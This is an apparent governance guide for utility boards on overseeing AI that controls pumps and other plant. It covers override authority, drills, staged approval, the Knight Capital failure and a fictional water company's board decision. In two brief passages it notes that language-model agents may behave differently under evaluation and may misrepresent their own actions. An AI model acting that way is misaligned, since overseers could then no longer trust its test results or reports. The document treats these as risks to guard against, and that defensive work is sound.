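Microsoft's office software, Microsoft 365, failed for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November. According to Eurasia Review, a hidden software fault surfaced when network traffic changed and some of the gateways that carry it had less capacity than usual. The failure disrupted email and other services that depended on it. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for both days because lawyers couldn't reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents. England's NHS Supply Chain had delays to incoming orders,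 but its warehouses and transport kept working, and staff could telephone customers.

In Hamilton, New Zealand, residents could still pay bills at the council's counter, but they couldn't pay online or submit some applications. When Microsoft began to restore its services, the council kept its own online services closed over the weekend. It checked them and reopened them one at a time, finishing by the afternoon of Monday 16 November. It was sensible to accept a few more days of inconvenience to be sure that each service worked.

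A hasty restart is riskier with an agent, because it may try to finish what it was doing. Eurasia Review gives the example of a hospital agent that orders medical supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. When the connection returns, the agent's record still shows the order as unconfirmed, and if it orders again, the hospital gets two shipments. But keeping the agent switched off could delay supplies the hospital urgently needs. Somebody has to compare the order number with the supplier's records and check that the original approval still holds.

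Good design reduces this problem. If every order carries a unique number and the supplier ignores any order whose number it has already received, sending the order twice has the same effect as sending it once. Engineers call such a request idempotent. Many physical commands can work this way too. "Set the pump to 70%" is safe to repeat, but repeating "raise the pump speed by 10%" raises the speed again.

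Before the accountable owner allows an AI back into service, the company should find out why it stopped, account for every task it left unfinished, and check that its data is current. Otherwise, an AI that has been off for three days may act on tank levels that are three days old. It is also sensible to restart the AI with less authority, perhaps having it recommend pump speeds for a day before it sets them again.

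### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market for 45 minutes while staff tried to work out why. The software followed fixed rules and wasn't AI, but the case shows what can happen when a fast automated system has no working stop. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

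The fault was years old and lay in SMARS, the automated router Knight used to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. A function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

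In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg and install the new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No written procedure required a second person to check the work.

Knight's staff were sent a warning on the morning of the failure, before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

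Seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders without a signal to stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

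At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse because orders reaching those servers then triggered Power Peg there too.

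Knight noticed the problem quickly, then spent the rest of the 45 minutes on a diagnosis it could have made with the router disconnected. It had no procedure for halting the router if the router behaved abnormally. The SEC concluded that Knight needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect". A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would probably have prevented most of the loss, even if someone had taken ten minutes to apply it. Knight knew how to build automatic stops, since one of its trading groups had them for certain strategies.

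Knight missed the gap in its reviews because it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it had fixed that one system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule on market access, but the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. Similarly, a director who reads that a utility "has an override process" should notice that this doesn't establish whether the override itself is adequate.

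Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the SEC (2013)'s first enforcement action under that rule.

### Permission to stop, and protection afterwards

An operator who has to ask before stopping the AI will lose time and may not get an answer. Whoever is on shift, including a temporary worker on a public holiday, should therefore have written authority to stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop function, but operators may not use it if they fear the consequences.

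Operators judge whether they can safely override the AI by what happened to the last person who did. Suppose an operator stops the AI at Hill Road, the alarm turns out to be false and the company wastes £2,000 of treated water. If the manager asks for a written explanation, other operators will hesitate next time, even if the policy allows overrides. The company should commit to not disciplining anyone for an override made in good faith, even a mistaken one. That protection needn't cover sabotage or switching the AI off to avoid learning how it works.

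A needless override usually costs much less than a missed one. If stopping the AI costs £2,000 and failing to stop it when it is wrong costs £1 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 0.2%, so an operator who is only slightly worried should stop it. Counting the harm to people who drink the water would strengthen the case for stopping.

Stopping an AI immediately can be dangerous. For example, switching off the AI that manages a grid's batteries during the evening peak could cause the blackout the operator is trying to prevent. For systems like this, engineers should work out beforehand which kind of stop is safe in which conditions, and put the answer on one page beside the operator's screen. If no stop is safe, the AI has been given more control than the fallback can take over.

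Frequent needless overrides are still worth investigating because they wear out staff, lose the savings that justified the AI, and may result from a confusing display or a badly placed alarm. The remedy is to fix the cause. Requiring a supervisor's approval would quickly reduce overrides, but it would bring back the 20-minute decision on the night shift.

### How well people supervise an AI

The time budget assumes that the operator notices the problem. Automation bias makes this less likely, because people follow a machine's wrong advice and miss problems that the machine also misses. Long quiet periods also make it harder to intervene, because an operator who has only watched for hours must suddenly understand what the plant is doing and act.

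Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested AI advice in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI that detected faults and recommended specific actions, and the other worked without it. The paper reports 47 participants, although its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. Each participant handled three faults, including one in which the reactor was at risk of overheating and many alarms went off in quick succession.

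The group with AI reacted and recovered faster, followed the operating procedure more accurately, set off fewer alarms and found the work less demanding. The consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups. But the people with AI scored lower on situational awareness (their grasp of what was going on) and on overall performance, which depended on how correctly they stabilised the plant. The paper's abstract gives the impression that awareness increased, so a director who read only the abstract would miss the main reason for caution.

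Recordings of where people looked suggest an explanation. During critical alarms, participants with AI concentrated on its suggestion and the control they had to adjust. They paid less attention to the written procedure and opened fewer of the screens that show other parts of the plant. This is efficient when the AI is right. But because Abbas and colleagues treated its suggestions as ideally correct, the experiment can't show whether participants would have caught bad advice, which is what a board most needs to know.

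Support tools can help. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students, with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators, used a system that identified the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

Simpler improvements may help too. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups on a simulator of the same kind of plant, and analysed the results of 87. The first group saw all alarms given equal weight, while the second saw the important alarms first. The other two groups also had on-screen procedures, and one of them had AI support as well. In the alarm flood, the second group made fewer errors than the first. If prioritising alarms had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise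 by luck about one time in 30. However, the researchers made about 30 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two were likely to look significant by luck. In the two easier faults, the two groups' error rates hardly differed.

The participants were students with an average age of 25, not experienced operators, and a short test can't reproduce a night shift after six months in which the AI has always been right. Habit could make real operators trust the AI more than these participants did, but experience could also help them spot errors faster. For a utility, the results justify improving the alarms before buying AI to help operators handle them, but not assuming that a person watching the screen will catch the AI's mistakes.

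Loss of manual skill is a slower problem. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, but does not quantify the loss. Lost practice is easier to estimate. For example, an operator who adjusts a dose by hand ten times a shift makes 1,500 adjustments over a year of 150 shifts. If the AI takes over 99% of them, the operator makes only 15 a year, and a new recruit may never learn the job properly.

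Running the plant without the AI at regular intervals lets operators keep their skills and shows the company whether the fallback still works. If the AI saves 10% of a pumping station's electricity, switching it off for one day in 30 gives up savings worth about 0.3% of the electricity bill.

### Unannounced drills

Operators shouldn't know the date of a drill, because it would then measure only how well they perform when they are ready. A few people should know, including a supervisor who can end the drill if a real problem arises. Faults that could hurt anyone should be practised on a simulator. Operators can practise switching a pumping station to its fallback on the live plant, once engineers have tried it in daylight with extra staff.

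The water company could set pass marks like these. The figures are invented, and the company should base its real ones on the time budget for each process.

| Drill | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| On a simulator at 3 a.m., the AI sets a dangerous chlorine dose | The operator orders a diversion within 17 minutes, without asking anyone |
| Staff take the AI at Hill Road out of use | The pumps are on fixed speed within 2 minutes, and pressure stays in its normal range |
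| The same, with the internet and the company's login service unavailable | The same |
| Someone stops an agent halfway through ten harmless tasks | No task continues after one minute, and every login fails |
| The AI's advice on a simulator includes five wrong recommendations among 50 | The operator rejects all five |
| Hill Road runs for a full day without the AI | No loss of supply, and no extra staff |

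The day shift's 17 minutes consist of 10 to notice, 5 to decide and 2 to act. The wrong recommendations cover what Abbas and colleagues did not. Their errors need to vary in size, because anyone would reject a dose ten times too high, while a dose 30% too low better tests whether people are still checking.

The company can take most of the timings from records it already keeps. Amazu and colleagues used only the simulator's log to measure reaction time, from the start of a fault until the participant switched a valve from automatic to manual. A real control system can also record that switch. Separate times for noticing, deciding and acting are more useful than a single total, because operators who are slow to notice a fault need a better alarm, while those who are slow to decide usually need clearer authority.

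If ten override drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 successes in a row, it could still be nearly 10%. The company should therefore drill every shift several times a year and combine the results, with a separate count for drills that staff knew about in advance.

If a shift fails the override test, the AI should go back to only making recommendations on that shift until the staff pass a repeat test. The company shouldn't punish the operators, who may have failed because the switch was behind a locked door or the instructions described an older version of the software.

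## Testing the answers and deciding

A board can ask all five questions and still approve a bad proposal, because the answers usually come from the manager who wants the system. In Antukh's turbine case, nobody had asked what would happen when the model was wrong in a physical environment. A good approval procedure gives directors evidence that doesn't come from the manager proposing the system.

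### Who decides what

It is better for firms to decide which AI proposals go to the board by the worst plausible result and by how much the AI may do on its own than by cost. Many firms send a proposal to the board only if it costs more than a set amount, so the board can miss a free software update that puts a model in control of a pump.

| Who decides | Which systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | AI that may act without approval where a mistake could injure people or cut off many customers | Scheduling a whole network's pumps |
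| Board committee | AI that only recommends such actions, or takes them after an operator approves | Suggesting a chlorine dose |
| Management | AI whose mistakes are mild, visible and reversible | Drafting replies to customers |

Corporate Board Member's *AI Trust Is A Board-Level Issue* leaves management to sort AI systems into categories and asks the board to challenge the boundaries between them. Directors could do this by asking which systems came closest to needing the full board's approval and why they didn't need it.

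This procedure also needs a way to bring in tools that staff build for themselves. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends formal approval once an agent connects to company systems, spreads across teams or takes actions with serious consequences.

A proposal for the full board could go through these steps:

1. The sponsor describes the system on one page, and the head of risk decides who must approve it.
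2. Management sends the full paper two weeks before the meeting.
3. A committee visits the plant and watches the demonstrations.
4. The board hears from the sponsor and others, then discusses the proposal without the sponsor or the vendor in the room.
5. The board refuses, or approves one stage of use with conditions.
6. The accountable owner reports back before each new stage, and the board reviews the whole approval every year.

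### The paper and the speakers

The paper should start with the problem and compare the AI with the best non-AI solution. CISA's fictional generator case is a useful model because it sets requirements alongside the benefits. For example, collecting data for the AI must not use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. CISA also wants firms to consider whether they have the capacity to maintain the system.

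For AI agents, the World Economic Forum suggests asking whether the firm can define success without specifying every step. If the steps are fixed, ordinary automation is enough. It also wants each use of an agent authorised separately, even when the software is the same. This is sensible because an agent that drafts repair orders safely could still be dangerous if it schedules the repairs.

The rest of the paper should cover the worst plausible result, the evidence for each of the five answers, the full cost including staff time, how the firm would permanently stop using the system, and insurance. Touhill (2026), in *Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI*, suggests that directors ask whether the firm's insurance policies cover an AI failure that harms people outside the firm.

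At least three people besides the sponsor should speak:

- **A shift operator** can describe what they would do if the AI went wrong at 3 a.m., and whether they have ever done it. The chair may get a franker answer by visiting the control room before the meeting.
- **The safety engineer** can explain what would still protect the public if the AI sent the worst command it could. The engineer's written opinion should reach the board without the sponsor's edits.
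- **An outside reviewer** can report what they tested, and what they asked to see but didn't get. The board should choose the reviewer, who shouldn't be hoping for work from the vendor.

### Weak and sound answers

| Question | Weak answer | Sound answer | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | "The AI steering group" | One executive, who can suspend it without asking anyone | The signed appointment, and an evening phone call to the deputy |
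| What may it decide? | "It just optimises" | A list of commands, with a grade of authority and fixed limits for each | An engineer sends a command beyond a limit, and the equipment rejects it |
| What can it reach? | "It's behind our firewall" | Named data and equipment, by known routes, and nothing else | A tester uses the AI's login and fails to open other systems |
| Who watches it? | "The vendor does, around the clock" | An engineer who compares it with independent readings and acts at agreed thresholds | Someone feeds a false reading to a test copy, and staff notice it in time |
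| Can an operator overrule it? | "Yes, at any time" | The operator on shift can, alone, before harm occurs | The timed record of an unannounced night drill |

Most of the weak answers could be true. For example, the system may well be behind a firewall, but a director still wouldn't know what else behind the firewall it can reach.

Demonstrations are better evidence than documents, because a manager can write a convincing procedure the week before the meeting. A demonstration can also mislead if the vendor chooses the site and the test, so the reviewer should choose both.

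When directors ask who owns a system, the speed of the answer matters. Corporate Board Member treats any hesitation in naming the owner as a finding in itself. That would be unfair for a technical detail, which a careful manager may want to look up, but an executive who owns a system should already know that they own it.

A board should not let an AI control equipment while any of the five answers is inadequate, because good answers to four questions don't make up for a bad answer to the fifth. For example, an AI with an excellent owner and a thorough log can still drain a reservoir if the operator can't stop it. The board can still allow tests away from the plant.

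### Four stages of approval

Instead of approving an AI system in full or refusing it, a board can approve one stage at a time and decide in advance what evidence it will require before approving the next. The table illustrates this with invented figures for an AI that schedules pumps to fill reservoirs.

| Stage | What the AI does | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Schedules simulated pumps | The AI has an accountable owner and no connection to the plant |
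| Advice only | Proposes schedules that operators may follow | In a simulation of the past year, including its hottest week and worst burst main, no reservoir falls below its minimum |
| Limited control | Runs a few stations that have plenty of stored water | Six months of advice includes no dangerous schedule and saves at least 5% of the electricity; every shift passes an override drill |
| Wider control | Runs every station | Twelve months of limited control pass with no threat to supply; all stations return to their fallback together, at night, within 15 minutes |

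CISA recommends starting with simple tests that engineers can repeat quickly, then moving to more realistic ones with real hardware. For the pumps, engineers could connect a real station controller to a simulated reservoir and check that the controller rejects dangerous commands. They should introduce the AI into the working plant only after these tests.

Even a good test environment misses some of what happens in a real plant. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents built on language models may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. Giving the AI limited control helps with both problems because it tests the AI in real conditions where a mistake would do little harm.

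As with override drills, a clean record proves less than it seems to. After 180 days without a dangerous schedule, the system could still produce about six a year, and after 365 days, about three. The operating limits and the override must therefore stay in place even at the final stage. The record must also cover difficult conditions, because six quiet winter months are little guide to how the system will perform in a heatwave.

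Under staged approval, each stage makes the project harder to stop. By the third stage the firm has paid for the software, trained its staff and announced the savings. The contract should let the firm leave at the end of any stage without a penalty, and the board should approve money for one stage at a time. The owner should be able to move the AI back a stage without waiting for a meeting.

### What sends a system back for approval

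An approval covers a particular system doing a particular job. If either changes, the evidence behind the approval may no longer apply.

| Event | Why the old approval may not hold | Before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The same readings may lead to different decisions | The owner reruns the tests, including those of the operating limits |
| New data source | A faulty or manipulated source can now influence the AI | Engineers test the source and update the access map; the AI only gives advice while they compare results |
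| Wider authority | A mistake can do more harm | The body that approved the system decides again, on new evidence |
| Change of vendor, including a sale of the company | Different people, contracts and laws may apply | The firm repeats its access tests and legal review; a replacement product starts in the test environment |

The World Economic Forum's list of triggers also includes incidents, drift and changes in where or how the firm uses the system. For a pump scheduler, a new hospital on the network would be a trigger, because a loss of supply would then do more harm.

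A vendor may release a new version every month, and directors who had to examine each one would soon stop reading the papers. The accountable owner can approve a version that passes the same tests and needs no new authority, then list it in the regular report to the board. The board needs to decide again only if the results are worse than those the board relied on, or if the AI will do something new. Corporate Board Member suggests that directors ask what has changed instead of "did we approve this".

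All of this depends on the vendor giving notice of changes. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, by the Australian law firm MinterEllison, advises boards to look for a notice requirement in the contract. The company using the system also needs the right to keep the old version running while it tests the new one.

### Defending one decision as if in court

In *From systems of record to systems of trust* (2026), Rohan Sharma proposes a "synthetic subpoena" drill, in which management has to defend one high-stakes decision by an AI agent as if under legal scrutiny. Sharma argues that if leaders can't trace the decision back to defined objectives and human intent, the system shouldn't be operating.

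The World Economic Forum published this as a "board-level playbook", but it is one author's opinion, not the Forum's. Bochman, who recommends the exercise to water boards, mistakenly credits it to members of the Forum. He also suggests a version that simulates an order from a regulator.

Sharma doesn't explain how to run the drill. A board could do it this way:

1. A director picks a decision from the AI's log without warning management.
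2. Management has two working days to produce the log entry, the model version, the rule that allowed the action and the name of whoever approved that rule.
3. The company's lawyer questions the accountable owner for an hour in front of the directors.
4. Someone from another department checks the documents against the original records.

The lawyer should advise beforehand whether a real court could later demand the papers produced in the drill. If the AI isn't yet in service, the director can pick a decision from the test environment.

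The drill is a good way to find missing records and unclear authority. Suppose an AI stopped a pump at five o'clock on a hot afternoon and the reservoir fell to 40%. The owner may be able to show the forecast the AI used, but then discover that an engineer had lowered the minimum level from 50% in the spring without approval.

It is much less reliable at finding out why the AI acted. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent's logs can be too long and repetitive to interpret easily. If several agents share a task, it can be hard to tell which one caused an error. An agent may also misrepresent what it did, so its explanation shouldn't count as proof.

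One decision is also a very small sample. If 1% of the AI's decisions are untraceable, checking one at random will miss the problem 99 times out of 100, and checking 30 will miss it about three times out of four. An automatic check that every log entry is complete would find missing entries much faster.

A bad decision can also pass the drill. Sharma worries most about an agent that pursues a poor target very well, such as a purchasing agent that bargains so hard that a critical supplier collapses. Each of its decisions would trace back to an objective that people had set, so the lawyer should also ask who would suffer if the AI fully achieved its objective.

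Sharma's rule for stopping a system is sensible if "trace" means showing who allowed the AI to act and for what purpose. It would be too strict if it required a full explanation of how the model works, since an owner can be accountable for a system without explaining every output.

### A water company asks to let AI schedule its pumps

A fictional water company serves 400,000 people through 14 pumping stations, each filling its own reservoir. It spends £2 million a year on electricity for pumping. In January 2027 management asks the board to let a vendor's AI schedule all the pumps from 1 February, and forecasts a saving of 12%, or £240,000 a year. The vendor has already connected its system for a trial.

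| Question | Management's answer | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The director of operations, who can suspend it alone and has no bonus tied to the saving; the head of network control deputises | Yes |
| What may it decide? | When each pump starts and stops; station controllers reject any command that would take a reservoir below 50% or above 95%, or leave water standing for more than three days | Yes |
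| What can it reach? | "The vendor's platform is secure and independently certified" | No |
| Who watches it? | An engineer compares predicted reservoir levels with separate sensors every day; an alarm alerts the operator if they differ by five percentage points for an hour | Yes |
| Can an operator overrule it? | "The control room can take over at any time" | No |

The answer on access describes the vendor's security but leaves out what the AI can reach. A director asks how the schedules get to the pumps, and the head of technology says they come from the vendor's cloud over a connection that is always open. The director then asks what else someone with the vendor's login could reach. The head of technology believes only the pumps, but the outside reviewer has tried the login and got into the treatment works' network.

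The vendor may say its product has to run in its cloud, but not every such system does. According to the Australian Water Association's *How a major water provider used AI to cut pump-station energy costs*, Melbourne Water kept its pumping AI on a computer with no connection to the internet or the utility's wider network. The utility's local control system also limited what the AI could set.

The chair asks the shift operator when she last overrode the AI. She has done it once, during the day, at one station's panel, and it took four minutes. The control room has no single switch to override the AI at all 14 stations. Using the panels would also return the pumps to fixed schedules from 2022, which leave one district short of water in summer.

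The safety engineer then points out a gap in the operating limits. The controllers can reject a bad command, but they do nothing if no command arrives. If the connection failed while the AI had the pumps off to avoid the evening electricity price, the pumps would stay off. A half-full reservoir lasts about three hours in the evening. Each of the two night crews needs 40 minutes per station, so together they could restart only eight of the 14 stations in that time, and up to six districts could run out of water.

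A director also asks where the 12% came from. It was the vendor's best month at another utility. Public figures show how much the choice of period can matter. Envirotec's *Energy management system boosts utility's energy and environmental efficiency* (2023) reports that a pump-planning product in a Scottish Water trial saved 10% on average and 12% in its best month. The California Energy Commission (2024) found a smaller effect in a pilot of software for managing water demand, which cut energy use by 4.03% over five days each time the utility used it. The headline about Melbourne Water refers to a 20% cut in energy costs, but the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, described this as an expected saving.

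The board adopts a working estimate of 10%, or £200,000 a year, and a cautious estimate of 4%, or £80,000 a year. The licence costs £60,000 a year, so on the cautious estimate the project would barely pay for itself.

### What waiting costs

The board prefers to go through the stages, which would delay full control by 21 months. During the advice stage, operators would follow the AI's schedules in alternate weeks, so the company could measure the saving and still get half of it. Alternate days, which Luo and colleagues used for cooling systems, would work less well here because the water left in a reservoir at midnight affects the next day's pumping.

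In the limited stage, the AI would run four stations that together use 40% of the electricity, while the other ten would continue to receive advice in alternate weeks. This would achieve 70% of the full saving.

| Stage | Dates | Share of the full saving | Saving forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | February to April 2027 | None | £50,000 |
| Advice only | May to October 2027 | 50% | £50,000 |
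| Limited control | November 2027 to October 2028 | 70% | £60,000 |
| **Total** | **21 months** | | **£160,000** |

The delay would cost about 40p for each person served, or 16p if the true saving is 4%. If a long loss of supply would cost the company £4 million, the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of one by at least four percentage points. Nobody can measure the reduction precisely, but one that large seems plausible for a system whose fallback has never worked across the whole network. The £4 million leaves out any harm to patients in a hospital without water.

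The company may not need to give the AI control. Envirotec describes the product in the Scottish Water trial as helping operators plan their pumping, so a large saving may be possible while people still make the decisions. If operators followed good advice every week, giving the AI control might add little except convenience. The board therefore asks management to show what AI control would add before management seeks approval for the limited stage.

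### The minute

> **20 January 2027. Item 6: AI pump scheduling.** The board considered management's paper of 6 January and heard from the director of operations, the head of technology, a shift operator, the safety engineer and an outside reviewer. It found the answers on ownership, decisions and monitoring adequate. It found the answer on access inadequate because the vendor's login reached the treatment works, and the answer on override inadequate because the pumps could stay off if the connection failed and the control room could not restart them together. The board refused to let the AI control any pump. It approved tests from 1 February with no connection to the plant, and advice to operators from 1 May, provided that the simulation shows no reservoir below its minimum and management has met the first two of four conditions. (1) By 31 January, the head of technology closes the vendor's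 connection, and the reviewer confirms that its login no longer works. (2) The AI receives only copies of readings that the plant sends out. (3) Before any request for control, the director of operations updates the fixed schedules. Every station must start its schedule automatically within 15 minutes of losing the AI, and one operator must be able to switch all 14 from the control room within five minutes, at night. (4) Any request for control includes a design that needs no standing connection from outside, a measured saving of at least 5%, and evidence of what control would add to advice. The board accepted that the delay could forgo savings of about £160,000 by October 2028. One director, Mr Hale, voted against because he would have allowed control of two stations from May. The director of operations will report on all four conditions on 20 October 2027.

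A minute that recorded only "approved, subject to management addressing the board's concerns" would be much weaker. Management could claim to have met that condition whatever it did, and a later board couldn't tell what the concerns were. Recording the reasons and the dissent also helps if the decision turns out badly, because courts and regulators may use the minutes to judge whether the directors took their duties seriously.

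### A utility with five staff

A very small utility has no risk department or safety engineer, but it can do the essential parts in an afternoon. The general manager is the accountable owner. One member of the board or council goes to the pumping station with an operator and an engineer from a neighbouring utility, who acts as the outside reviewer. The member and the engineer put the five questions to the operator as well as the manager.

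Then, at a quiet hour with the reservoir full, they disconnect the vendor's link, turn off the AI and check whether the pumps keep working. They can record on half a page what the AI may do, who can stop it, what happened in the test and when they will repeat it. They can also simplify the stages, so that the AI gives advice for a few months and then controls one pump.

The utility should decline if only one employee could run the plant without the AI, because that person will sometimes be ill or on holiday. It should also decline if the vendor won't let it turn the AI off or insists on permanent remote access.

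Sometimes the saving is too small to cover the cost of checking the AI. If the utility spends £15,000 a year on electricity for pumping, a 10% saving is worth £1,500, but two hours of checking a week at £30 an hour would cost £3,120 a year. An ordinary timer that runs the pumps when electricity is cheap could capture part of the saving and needs far less attention.

Boards should normally decline AI agents for now. Bochman reports that an earlier brief in his series advised that only the best-resourced water utilities should even consider experimenting with them. If a utility needs equipment that comes with an agent, it can buy the equipment with the agent turned off and check after every update that the agent is still off.

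## Whether board oversight makes a difference

The fictional water company's board stopped a dangerous proposal because its directors questioned a shift operator, listened to an outside reviewer and were willing to reject it. Surveys suggest that many real boards do much less, but the surveys offer very little evidence on whether doing more would prevent failures.

### What boards do now

In 2025 the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) surveyed people who serve on the boards of public companies. It gave 211 respondents a list of activities relating to AI oversight and asked which ones their board had performed. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide for NACD's members, report these answers:

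| Activity | Share of boards |
|---|---|
| Set aside agenda time to discuss AI | Just over 62% |
| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | Just under 25% |
| Assessed how AI might disrupt the company | 23% |
| Carried out an audit of where the company uses AI | 21% |
| Approved an annual budget for AI projects | Just over 11% |

Of these boards, 62% had discussed AI and 79% had not audited where the company uses it, so at least 41% had discussed AI without doing an audit. Some of them may have relied on a list that management drew up, which respondents might not have counted as an audit.

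NACD sells training to directors, and the directors who answer its surveys probably care more about good governance than most, so the true figures could be lower. The survey also leaves out the city councils that run many water utilities.

KPMG (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, reported in April that respondents to its survey rated almost three in four boards as having "only moderate or limited" expertise in AI. When Bochman repeats this finding to water boards, he shortens the description to "only limited", which makes the finding sound much worse. Moderate expertise may be enough for a director with good advisers.

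The figure comes from KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), an online survey of 2,110 executives in 20 countries, all at organisations with revenues of at least $100 million. It reflects the executives' opinions of the boards that oversee them. Executives are well placed to notice when directors ask confused questions, but they may also give a low rating to a board that rejected a project they favoured. KPMG sells advice on AI, so it benefits if boards feel unprepared.

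British directors also worry about their expertise. The Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom* describes a March 2025 survey of nearly 700 directors and business leaders, in which limited understanding of AI among managers and boards was one of the biggest barriers to adoption. A quarter were concerned that their organisation had no AI policy, strategy or data governance framework. Others may have lacked one without being concerned, so the total without one may be higher.

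According to Gartner's *8 Questions Boards of Directors Must Ask to Evaluate an AI Strategy*, 44% of Fortune 100 companies mentioned AI expertise in their directors' biographies by 2025, up from 26% a year earlier. Some of this increase may reflect rewritten biographies rather than new expertise, since rewriting a biography is much easier than learning how a model fails.

In KPMG's breakdown by sector, 63% of executives in energy and natural resources said their organisation had the capabilities and governance to manage AI's risks as it expands, compared with 61% in financial services and 56% in healthcare. In the survey that Nozomi Networks co-sponsored, only 11.9% had drawn up and checked a list of the AI decisions that could disturb a physical process. The two surveys reached different people, but the gap is large enough to justify a board asking for the list whenever an executive says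 that governance is in place.

All these figures are self-reported, so they can't show how well a board did what it claims. After the first 737 MAX crash, a Boeing director could truthfully have said that the board had set aside time for the subject, even though it allotted only five minutes of its regular December meeting to a legal memo covering the crash.

### How the published question lists compare

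Several organisations publish questions or principles for boards overseeing AI. The table compares five of these publications with the five questions, and separates the operator's override from the fallback that keeps the service running. The five include KPMG's *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026), written with the business school INSEAD, and two NACD guides, one by Sandlin and colleagues and one by Touhill.

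| Subject | Institute of Directors | Sandlin and colleagues | Touhill | KPMG | Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Named director or committee, and a manager | Accountable business leader | Only for data | Executive accountability, in general terms | Named executives for AI risks |
| Decisions | A person involved in high-stakes ones | Not covered | Not covered | Management defines which need a person | A person involved in high-stakes ones |
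| Access | Mainly personal data and security | Map of AI tools and the data they use | AI agents' access to data, with tests | Data protection and control of AI systems | Mainly data quality |
| Monitoring | Drift, alerts and escalation | Mainly business results | Mainly defence against attack | Audit trails, drift and incidents | Drift, errors and time to detect them |
| Override | Whether people can override the AI | Not covered | Not covered | Human oversight, in general terms | How often people override the AI |
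| Fallback | Loss of power or infrastructure | Not covered | A tested "plan B" | Business continuity, in general terms | Not covered |

Few of the sources cover override or fallback. The Institute of Directors and Gartner both cover override, and Touhill covers fallback. A list of what the AI may decide is at least as rare. KPMG comes closest by telling boards to have management define the decisions that must always involve people.

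The larger gap concerns physical equipment. The lists cover data thoroughly, but a utility's board also needs to know which pumps and breakers the AI can control. Gartner's suggestion to track how often people override the AI is useful, but the count doesn't show whether they did so in time. Touhill's "plan B" is for an AI that fails or becomes unavailable. It doesn't cover a chlorine controller that is running normally but choosing the wrong dose, so a firm could have an excellent plan B and no quick way to switch to it.

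This is probably because these guides are for every kind of company. In a bank or a shop, AI mostly handles information, and staff can usually correct a bad output later.

The World Economic Forum's material is harder to put in the table because it deals mainly with AI agents. Besides the "synthetic subpoena" drill, Bochman recommends that water boards take one more exercise from the Forum's playbook, checking whether the directors' own liability insurance covers negligence involving AI agents. Neither exercise involves switching off an AI.

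A utility's board could still start with the general lists and add three questions. Which equipment can the AI command? How many minutes does an override take at night? When did staff last run the plant without the AI?

### Does better oversight mean fewer failures?

These surveys link governance to commercial success. None of them counts AI failures in a plant, so they cannot show whether board oversight prevents such failures.

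KPMG classes 11% of the organisations in its survey as "AI leaders" and reports that 45% of them have board-level AI expertise, compared with 20% of the others. But it defines leaders by how far they have adopted AI and deployed agents, so a firm with a poor safety record could qualify. For a utility, using more AI means more risks as well as more benefits. The comparison therefore doesn't show that expert boards make AI safer.

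In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), organisations that had clearly defined who was accountable for AI outcomes were more than three times as likely as others to report an established return on investment. Naming an owner may well help a project succeed. But some firms may name an owner only once a project is making money, and well-run firms may be more likely both to name owners and to earn a return. Executives who are optimistic about AI may also give favourable answers to both questions.

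Boeing, Blue Bell and Knight Capital are better evidence of how weak oversight allows harm. A Boeing director who had asked what would happen if one sensor failed, and insisted on a demonstration, might have forced a design change. But the board might instead have accepted management's optimistic assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

These cases can't show how often oversight works, because they became famous after something went wrong. Court records don't include boards that never asked about safety and were lucky, or boards whose questions prevented an accident. A study of disasters alone would therefore find plenty of inattentive boards, but not how many equally inattentive boards had no disaster.

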